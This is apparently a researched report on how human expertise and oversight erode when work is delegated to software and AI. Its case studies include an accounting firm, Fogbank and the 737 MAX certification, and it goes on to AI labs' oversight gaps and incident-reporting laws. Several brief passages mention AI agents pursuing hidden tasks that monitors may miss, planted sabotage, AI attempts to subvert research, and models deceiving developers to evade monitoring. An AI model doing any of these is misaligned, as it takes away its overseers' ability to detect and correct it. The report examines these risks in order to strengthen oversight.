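1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + S

Here X is how precisely the community knows what everyone needs to know, X′ is X one period later, E is what people's efforts add, and S is how much the world changes in the meantime, making old knowledge less useful. Suppose S is 0.1 and X is 5. E must then be 5 in every period to keep X level. If AI halves E, X falls to 4.3 in the next period and would settle at 3.9 if E fell no further. But E may keep falling, because learning about a patient is less useful to a doctor who understands less about disease, and X would then fall further too.

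In the model, this spiral can reduce shared knowledge to nothing only if effort responds strongly to its reward, with an elasticity above 4. At an elasticity of exactly 4, a 10% cut in the reward for extra effort reduces effort by 34%. Above that level, a community can end up with either a lot of shared knowledge or none, depending on how much it starts with. More accurate AI raises the starting amount needed to avoid collapse, and beyond a certain accuracy shared knowledge always collapses. A community that has lost too much knowledge can't recover even if it switches the AI off.

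When effort is less responsive, knowledge doesn't collapse in this way, but more accurate AI still reduces it, and beyond some level of accuracy people are worse off in the long run. This follows partly from assuming that advice about a particular case is worthless to someone without general knowledge. That seems too strong, since a patient can benefit from the right prescription without understanding it. The model also assumes that nobody gets a personal reward for adding to shared knowledge, and that AI advice replaces effort. In the related model in *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), the result reverses when AI encourages people to explore, for example by offering competing hypotheses for them to evaluate.

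Nobody has measured the elasticity of effort that the collapse depends on. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) expect it to vary between occupations and to be low for doctors, lawyers and engineers, who have licences and reputations to protect. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise say that compulsory training makes effort less elastic. The licensed professions that check high-stakes AI may therefore be among the least vulnerable.

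The best real-world example so far is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms. Catrinescu reports about 1,400 new questions in July 2026, down from more than 200,000 a month at the 2014 peak. But the decline began long before ChatGPT, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may now be sharing some of the same knowledge in private.

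Kallel and El Louadi's most important objection is that AI can produce general knowledge itself, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension of their model, where shared knowledge never reaches zero, though more accurate advice still lowers it. But they treat AI's contribution as fixed, whereas better AI would probably contribute more. If that contribution grows fast enough, shared knowledge could increase overall. Human reviewers would benefit only if they learned enough of it to recognise an AI system's mistakes.

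Acemoglu and colleagues consider making AI advice less accurate on purpose so that people keep learning. Kallel and El Louadi reply that no developer has an incentive to make its product worse. Sharing human knowledge better is more practical, and it always helps in the original model. The method of sharing matters, though. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that replacing several specialised AI systems with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect.

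Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the original model leaves out older experts whose main work is preserving and passing on knowledge. AI advice wouldn't discourage them, because they aren't trying to solve a problem of their own, and even a few of them would prevent a complete collapse. Robbins proposes paid positions in which senior practitioners audit AI systems over long periods. This could work well while there are enough people to fill the positions. In the profession of 100 reviewers, 67 people have at least ten years' experience today. In thirty years there would be 20, all of whom joined after AI had taken over the juniors' work.

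## How do institutions lose control of work they delegate?

An institution can employ many experienced people and still lose control of work it is responsible for. Actual control requires the formal authority to approve, change or stop the work, knowledge of when to use that authority, and a workable alternative.

### An accounting firm that forgot its own work

In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied a Finnish accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. Its staff track clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, which lose value every year. In Finland, the loss of value a company records in its accounts can differ from the loss it claims for tax. Someone has to track the difference for every asset, because a mismatch grows over the years and becomes hard to trace.

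In 2008 the firm bought software that did this automatically and filled in the tax forms. It wasn't AI in today's sense, but it was very reliable, and queries from the tax office almost stopped. The accountants began to submit the reports without checking them, although they were still legally responsible for them. When the tax office did ask a question, one accountant copied the answer the software suggested.

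In 2015 managers withdrew the software because they wanted one standard system for all accounting. The accountants asked for some features in the new system, but couldn't list everything they needed because they didn't know everything the old software had done. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that the firm left out one function that seemed a luxury, the one that allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax figures.

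Nobody did this by hand either. The firm found out months later, when clients and the tax agency asked why the balance sheets didn't match. It had to pay consultants from the software's maker to trace the errors, and one client asked how it could still trust the firm's figures.

The loss therefore went unnoticed for the seven years the firm used the software, and for some time afterwards. The earlier of the two papers gives different details, reporting that the firm used the software for more than a decade and that two years of allocations were missing.

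### The vicious circle

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a circle that reinforces itself:

1. The work is tedious, so accountants let the software do it.
2. The software gets it right, so they stop following how it works, keeping up with tax law and checking the results.
3. Their skills fade, or never develop.
4. Doing the work by hand would now be harder, so they rely on the software even more.

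A similar cycle occurs among managers. The software saves time and causes no visible problems, so managers see no reason to insist on training, and the accountants pay even less attention. This firm had made one accountant responsible for attending outside courses and teaching the others. Managers only encouraged the rest to attend, and one accountant recalled tuning out of the internal sessions because the software handled the rules. Nobody tested their skills. The designated expert left soon after the firm withdrew the software.

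The software could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely read the explanations. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think this feature may even have encouraged the accountants to rely on the software, because they knew they could get an explanation if they needed one. This is discouraging for developers who hope that explanations will keep people able to check AI.

Since skills are hard to measure, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest watching for lapses in attention instead. The firm could have tracked training attendance, how often anyone opened the explanations, and how many reports the accountants corrected before filing. The number of corrections would have been hard to interpret, though, because there is little to correct when software rarely makes mistakes. The firm would have learned more by asking each accountant to work out one client's figures by hand every year and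 compare them with the software's. This would have taken some hours and probably exposed the problem years earlier.

The accountants recovered. They studied old client files, worked out the software's rules from its spreadsheets, attended compulsory training and wrote manuals. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017. The loss was never locked in, partly because the software's maker still employed people who understood the work.

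This is a single case that relies heavily on memory. The researchers interviewed 16 people, some of them several times, but in 2018 they could identify only three who had used both the old system and the new one. Nobody had measured the accountants' skills in 2008. One of the three had never done this work by hand, so her difficulties came from never learning the skills rather than losing them. A badly planned change of software also contributed to the errors. Still, someone who understood the work would probably have noticed that a step was missing.

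### A material that nobody had made for years

The US nuclear weapons programme couldn't hire a supplier to restore its knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a classified material used in the W76 submarine warhead. Nobody had automated this work. The government stopped making Fogbank in the early 1990s and dismantled the plant, apart from a small pilot facility. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, the programme had kept few records of the process in the 1980s. By 2000 almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

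The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed Fogbank again to refurbish the W76. In 2000 it listed the material as one of the project's highest risks. The loss had therefore gone unrecognised for up to a decade, and NNSA underestimated it even after that.

NNSA sensibly planned to open a new plant by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process, and meanwhile to experiment in the pilot facility and consider a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late. NNSA stopped funding the pilot work in 2003 to pay for other weapons, and resumed it only partly in 2004. It had also dropped the substitute early on, partly because the Navy preferred a material proven in nuclear tests, and partly because NNSA was confident it could make Fogbank again. NNSA had warned against this kind of confidence in its own review of an earlier warhead.

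In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to solving the production problems, $23 million to a substitute, and $24 million to keeping the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay.

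NNSA denied having lost the knowledge. In its reply to GAO, reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that any new production line for such a complex material would have run into difficulties, but conceded that the retirements had made the job harder. The Center itself argued that GAO had found bad management, not a lack of expertise.

GAO's evidence supports part of this objection, because the delay in opening the plant was almost exactly as long as the delay to the warhead. With better management, NNSA might have relearned the process on schedule. But it needed two years of practice because so few people remembered how to make the material.

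Better records would have helped. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes how staff reconstructed the Fogbank process from whatever documents remained. At Rocky Flats, a closed plant that made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, workers documented every process in detail, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still uses their records. However, Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* points to an impurity as the key to the Fogbank problem. If the original workers depended on the impurity without realising that it mattered, even careful notes might have left it out.

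In the 1990s, a list of everyone who had made Fogbank and their likely retirement dates would have shown that the expertise was close to being lost. Making a small batch in the pilot facility every year or two would have been a stronger test, because it would have shown whether the remaining staff could still make the material. The pilot work in 2004 did reveal that certain techniques strongly affected the material's quality.

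### The regulator that didn't understand what it approved

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American airliner, but it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Investigators found that new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down, contributed to both crashes.

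The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the FAA delegated more of the aircraft's certification to Boeing over time. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before final approval, it had delegated 79 of 91.

These figures alone don't prove that the FAA had lost control. Aviation regulators around the world delegate, the FAA has done so for more than 50 years, and in many cases manufacturers' employees do over 90% of the certification work. Delegation is supposed to free the FAA's engineers to concentrate on new and risky designs.

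MCAS was such a design. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found in 2021 that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Yet the FAA and Boeing had both followed the established process. The House committee found several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA hadn't passed on important safety information, because no rule required them to. The FAA had the authority to refuse approval throughout, but it didn't have the information it needed to recognize that it should.

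Sometimes the FAA's experts did know enough but their managers overruled them, a problem that more training for engineers wouldn't have solved. The committee found that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists over a rudder cable on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787.

In October 2015, before the FAA approved the 737 MAX, an audit concluded that the agency had no effective staffing model for overseeing delegated work, so it could not reliably calculate how many people it needed. Without that figure, nobody could measure the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight an activity needs and the oversight it gets. In 2021 the inspector general reported that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office were still struggling to balance certification with oversight. The agency was also still short of engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's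 *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

There had been other warnings. In 2013 the 787 was grounded after two battery fires. Accident investigators later found that Boeing's safety assessment had left out the most severe effects of such a fire, and that the FAA had missed the omission. In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had experienced "undue pressure".

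So evidence of weak oversight existed more than five years before the first 737 MAX crash. The accident record was much more reassuring, since U.S. airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The House committee thinks this safety record made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

The FAA could have learned more by regularly redoing a random sample of the checks it delegated and recording how many errors it found. For every new system that might cause a crash, it could also have asked which of its own engineers could explain how the system might fail. If nobody could explain MCAS, the FAA would have found out before the aircraft carried passengers.

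It is less certain that the FAA's oversight had declined. The committee's report, written by staff of its Democratic majority, doesn't compare the 737 MAX with earlier aircraft that the FAA had examined more thoroughly. The agency may never have had enough capacity, and a more complicated aircraft may have exposed the shortage. In a 2020 survey, 54% of the FAA's certification staff said the agency didn't delegate appropriately, but they answered after the two 737 MAX crashes.

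### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, propose a way to measure the loss of formal authority. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. Their central concept is the decisive coalition, a group that can settle a decision regardless of what everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end this power.

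In a five-person panel that awards research grants by majority vote, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so there are ten such coalitions.

Moon and Boudreaux identify three routes by which people can lose control:

- People lose their say. If two members leave and nobody replaces them, two people can now decide for everyone.
- AI gains a say. The panel might give a computer program a vote, or several.
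- AI sets the agenda. A program might choose 20 of 200 applications for the panel to consider. People still cast every vote, but they can't fund the other 180.

The model provides three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. The table below applies these metrics to the grants panel as it gives one program more votes while still deciding by majority.

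| Votes held by the program | Votes needed to win | Decisive coalitions that include the program | Smallest decisive coalition | Minimal coalitions | Minimal coalitions of people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 16 | Three people | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 of 7 | 26 of 32 | The program and two people | 15 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 of 9 | 31 of 32 | The program and one person | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 of 11 | 32 of 32 | The program alone | 1 | 0 |

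When the program gets its first two votes, the smallest group that can win a vote still has three members, but one of them must now be the program. Three people who agree can no longer settle anything without a fourth person or the program. Someone who tracked only the size of the group would miss this change. Once the program has four votes, the people can overrule it only if all five agree. With six, it decides everything, though the five people still attend the meetings and vote.

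The last row is what Moon and Boudreaux call a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. An organisation could track how close it is to this state, but it would also have to check who is in the coalition. A panel of five people that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition, all five members, even though AI has no power over it.

The result also depends on what counts as a member. Suppose the six automated votes belonged to six copies of the same program. If the copies always voted alike, they would decide everything, just as the single program does. But an auditor who listed each copy separately would find 462 minimal coalitions and might wrongly conclude that power was widely shared.

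The auditor needs to check agenda control separately. If the auditor looks only at the 20 applications on the shortlist, people appear to have complete control. For each of the other 180, the auditor needs to check whether any group of panel members could bring it back for a vote. If no group could, the program, which has no vote, has the final say over 90% of the applications.

### Votes without control

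Informal influence is the most serious omission from a count based on official voting rules. Suppose the program has no votes and only makes recommendations, but two of the five panel members always follow them. It needs to persuade only one more member, exactly as if it controlled two votes. The official count would still show ten minimal coalitions made up only of people.

Voting records might reveal that a panel is deferring to a program that recommends decisions on applications, but frequent agreement isn't enough evidence, because the program may be right. The panel could ask members to write down their own choice on some applications before they see the recommendation. It could then check how often they change their minds, and whether they also do so when the recommendation is poor.

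The count also doesn't measure the quality of people's judgement. A tired member who hasn't read the applications counts the same as an expert who has. The accounting firm's staff had full authority over their reports the whole time they used the software, and only the FAA could approve the 737 MAX, so a count of who had the final say would have shown no loss of human control in either case. A broader analysis might have detected Boeing's influence over the information that reached the FAA, which resembles agenda control. But nothing in the model would have shown that the people who knew how to make Fogbank were retiring.

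A loss of votes does not necessarily make decisions worse, either. If the program predicts which research will succeed better than the panel does, giving it a vote may improve the awards. The metrics can show that people have less power over the outcome, but someone still has to judge whether any improvement is worth that loss and whether people could take the power back.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, such as in military operations and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making if needed, which would require keeping expertise and institutional knowledge. This second recommendation covers much of what the coalition counts miss. In 2014 the accounting firm would have scored perfectly on a count of votes, but its staff would have struggled to produce one client's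 tax report by hand.

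## Is oversight keeping pace inside the companies that build AI?

AI developers build their own systems, so unlike the accounting firm, they have no outside software maker to turn to for help. They now use AI to write code, run experiments and test new models, so the people who would have to notice a flaw in an AI system do less of the work that taught them how such systems function.

### Demand for oversight and its supply

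*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of an oversight gap, the difference between the oversight that work needs and the oversight it gets, to research and development (R&D) at companies that build AI. It defines oversight as the extent to which people understand AI R&D and use that understanding to control the results, for example by checking AI-written code for errors. Even a company with capable reviewers can have a large gap if it skips reviews to save time or money.

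Automation can increase the need for oversight. AI systems produce code, experiments and decisions faster than people do, and they may make more mistakes, for instance because someone has tampered with their training data. If progress speeds up, each decision also matters more, because the next model could be a bigger advance than the last.

Meanwhile, the company may become less able to provide that oversight. It may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may no longer know the code well enough to spot errors. Results that rely on unfamiliar mathematics are harder to check, and people under time pressure check less carefully.

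Automation can also narrow the gap. It gives researchers more time for checking, though Chan and colleagues note that they may use that time to make models more capable instead. AI agents leave logs and written reasoning that auditors can read, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff wouldn't accept. AI tools might review work better or more cheaply than people, and more capable systems might make fewer mistakes to begin with.

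Suppose a lab makes 1,000 changes to its code each week, and 100 of them need close review. Its staff have time to review 120 but review only 90. Then AI multiplies the number of changes by eight.

| | Changes a week | Need close review | Get it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Eight times as many changes, staff review all they can | 8,000 | 800 | 120 | 680 |
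| As above, but half as many changes need review | 8,000 | 400 | 120 | 280 |
| As above, and software reliably reviews another 270 | 8,000 | 400 | 390 | 10 |

An eightfold rise in output could leave the gap at 680 changes or at 10, depending on how many changes are risky and how reliable the lab's reviewing software is. The lab can't work out either factor from the amount of code it produces.

### How much code AI writes, and who reads it

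In May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its production software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The share was in the low single digits in February 2025. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* quotes OpenAI as saying that AI assistance is "embedded in day-to-day R&D workflows", but the quote doesn't include a percentage.

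Anthropic's engineers also ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. If they work the same hours, each line now gets an eighth of the human time it used to. Suppose they previously spent half their time writing code and the other half planning, discussing and reviewing it. Even if they no longer write any code, each line gets at most a quarter of the planning and review it once did. A commenter on a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, used similar reasoning to show that output could at most double if every line still needed as much work besides coding as before.

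Each line of code therefore almost certainly gets less human attention than before. This could be fairly harmless if much of the extra code is tests and small tools that nobody would have bothered to write before, or if AI uses more lines for the same job. It is more worrying if the extra code controls how Anthropic trains or monitors its models.

None of these figures measures how much AI-written code a person reads before the company uses it. Anthropic has said its researchers now spend more of their time reviewing and directing agents, but they could review for more hours a week and still cover a smaller share of the work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the risks from agents working inside the companies. Secure AI Now reports that such agents often have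 permissions comparable to those of human employees, and that METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of their actions. Without such requirements, engineers may still review agents' work carefully, but how carefully depends on their habits.

### What Anthropic's engineers say about their skills

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 employees, publishing the results that December as *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. More than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to Claude. Some worried that their technical skills were fading, while others said Claude had helped them work in areas they didn't know well. A few solved some problems without Claude to stay in practice.

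People need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it, a problem Anthropic called a paradox of supervision. Some engineers said they used Claude mainly where they could already recognise a good answer, an ability they had built by coding without AI.

The survey can't show whether anyone's skills had declined, because Anthropic asked for opinions and didn't test people without Claude. The results are also more than a year old, and people have handed over much more of the work since. The Next Web describes an Anthropic engineer who hadn't written any code in five months. That engineer may still be excellent at finding faults in code, and Anthropic could check by planting some for the engineer to find.

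### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects. The table shows which part of the oversight gap each metric helps measure and what information is public.

| Metric | Informs | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI's scores on AI research tasks | Extent of automation and AI progress only | Companies commonly publish scores |
| 2. Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Need | Outside researchers have run related trials |
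| 3. Share of planted AI sabotage that a company catches | Capacity | Related experiments, which may not reflect real working conditions |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | Need | Several companies publish results |
| 5. Fall in the computing needed for a given score | Extent of automation and AI progress only | Outside researchers publish estimates |
| 6. Staff surveys on AI use | Capacity | Anthropic has published some |
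| 7. AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Need, oversight done | Apparently no company figures |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Oversight done | Apparently no company figures |
| 9. Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Need, oversight done | Apparently no company figures |
| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | Need | Companies have disclosed individual incidents |
| 11. Number and performance of researchers | Capacity, oversight done | Partly visible on sites such as LinkedIn |
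| 12. How a company divides its computing power | Extent of automation only | Anthropic has published a snapshot |
| 13. Computing as a share of R&D spending | Extent of automation only | Apparently no regular company figures |
| 14. What AI may do without human approval | Need | Apparently no complete list |

Companies mostly publish test results for their models, which can help market them. They have less reason to publish defects that their reviewers missed. Chan and colleagues recognise this and suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps releasing only totals for the whole industry.

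In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced measurements of how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it allocates computing power. The paper included Anthropic's own figures for all three at one point in time. One set of figures can't show a decline, but it can serve as a baseline if Anthropic repeats the measurements in the same way.

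Metric 9 comes closest to measuring the gap. A company would take a random sample of AI-generated work and record how closely people had reviewed it, what defects were found, and whether they were found before or after the work went into use. More defects would suggest a wider gap. Fewer defects would be harder to interpret, because the AI might be making fewer mistakes or later checks might be missing more of them. The company could tell these apart by having a separate team check some of the work with the same thoroughness each time.

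Only metrics 3, 6 and 11 provide information about capacity, and none of them measures whether a company's own researchers can still find errors without AI. A company could catch all the planted sabotage because its monitoring software is good, while its staff understand less and less of the work. Headcount is also an ambiguous sign of capacity. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so a company might hire more researchers even as each one oversees far more work.

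Surveys are the easiest metric to collect but among the least reliable. vibecodehq reports a March 2026 poll in which the median estimate from 130 Anthropic staff was that they produced about four times as much with the company's most capable model. METR's earlier experiment with programmers showed that people are poor judges of how much AI changes their productivity.

The conclusion of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report nonetheless rested mainly on the survey answers of 16 staff. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) judged in May that the evidence didn't adequately support this conclusion, and criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions.

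### METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving

METR later examined much better evidence. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the review took about two and a half people working full-time. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

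METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic's score on this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were.

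METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that METR confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the cause. METR also found no bottleneck holding progress back. However, AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

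The public can check only part of the evidence on whether oversight is keeping pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a serious reason, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't judge whether each one was necessary.

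METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR controlled the methods and conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence. METR also worked from records and interviews, and didn't ask to try the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

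In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The two versions are consistent, but readers of the public one would have thought Anthropic was more confident than it was.

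Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but says those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. METR published the review almost four months after that date, which at twice the earlier pace is nearly eight months' worth of progress. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

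### Assessors inside the building

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require the evaluators to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that it can't veto their conclusions.

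Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and a company understand about the company's systems. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, though its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a lot if it lasts until OpenAI has replaced the model the assessors studied.

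These assessors are in almost the opposite position to the FAA, which could have refused to approve the 737 MAX but lacked crucial information about it. METR has seen a great deal of Anthropic's information but can't stop a training run. Its access also depends on Anthropic's agreement, and the company could decline individual requests during the autumn assessment.

Access is still valuable. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress hadn't accelerated, apart from a single jump, whereas the acceleration is clear from the internal models. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests. Repeatable tests are essential for detecting slow erosion, because even a thorough assessment can't show whether oversight is weakening unless someone repeats it in the same way.

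### Does a faster company have weaker oversight?

METR mainly asked whether progress had accelerated and how much AI had contributed, and did not set out to measure whether checking had kept up. If research moves twice as fast but the number of reviewers and the way they work stay the same, each reviewer has twice as much to check. This makes a widening oversight gap likely, but its size depends on how error-prone the work is and how much of the checking can be automated.

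The companies have a reasonable case that they can compensate with automated monitoring. Software can read every line an agent writes and every action it takes, at the agent's speed. OpenAI and Anthropic are both exploring doing this continuously. METR's agreement that catastrophic risks from the July models were low also counts in Anthropic's favour, because METR had seen private evidence and was willing to criticise the company on other points.

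This case depends on whether the reviewing software is good enough, which a company can't settle permanently. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes experiments in which how often a monitor caught an agent pursuing a hidden task depended on how capable the monitor was relative to the agent. A company that upgrades its agents but keeps the old monitor could therefore weaken its oversight even if it dismisses no reviewers.

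*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to tie the pace of AI development to oversight. Companies would adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only after reaching a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This measure leaves out what the model learns in the second stage, when it practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems.

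Both companies have now published how their pretraining loss has fallen over the years. For the proposal to work, they would also need to measure their monitoring regularly, for example by planting serious errors in their agents' work and reporting how many they catch. Neither appears to have published such a record.

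## Why are sudden failures recorded and slow losses not?

The laws that make AI companies report to governments mostly concern incidents, which are events with a date, and cover little about how well reviewers catch errors. When reviewers get slightly worse every year, there is no single event to report.

### What counts as an incident

Suppose a radiology department uses software to find bleeds on head scans. Without the software, its radiologists used to catch 90 of every 100 bleeds and now catch 78, but nobody has been harmed yet.

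The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI ..." that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists these harms as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The radiologists' decline wouldn't count because it is neither a software malfunction nor one of these harms.

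A report becomes likely only if the software misses a bleed, the radiologist misses it too, and the patient dies. *Article 73* of the Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, then requires the software's maker to report the death within ten days and investigate. The maker has a reason to look for faults other than its own, so its investigation might reveal the radiologists' decline, but it doesn't employ the radiologists and can't easily test them.

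According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the Commission's draft guidance gives "significant drops in accuracy" of an AI system as an example of an incident or malfunction. The examples don't include a drop in the accuracy of the person checking the system.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, has a narrower definition. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law, gives four kinds of critical safety incident:

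- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

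Only the last of California's four incident categories can happen without harm. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". New York's RAISE Act, amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses almost the same four categories. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), says the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with California's 15 days.

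Public databases cover a wider range of events. The AI Incident Database collects alleged harms and near-harms involving AI, so it can include a mistake that somebody caught in time. The OECD's monitor finds incidents by scanning the news. The OECD's definition of an incident includes a "circumstance or series of events", which could cover a slow decline, but only if the decline leads to harm.

| System | What it records | Deadline for reporting | Would the fall from 90 to 78 count? |
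|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | AI failures that lead to serious harm | Usually 15 days after the maker or user becomes aware | No |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Almost the same four | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred | No |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near-harms | None | Only through a particular case |
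| OECD monitor | Incidents in the news | None | Only if it led to harm and made the news |

California and New York have one reporting channel that doesn't depend on an event. Large developers must send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. A company that found its reviewers falling behind its agents could report this in the summary. But the company decides what to assess, and the summaries are confidential. New York's new oversight office can add reporting requirements, so it could perhaps ask for reviewers' test results without a new law.

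### The duties that concern people

The EU AI Act does have rules on human competence. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them in operation, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 14 Human Oversight Deployer Requirements* summarises. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them.

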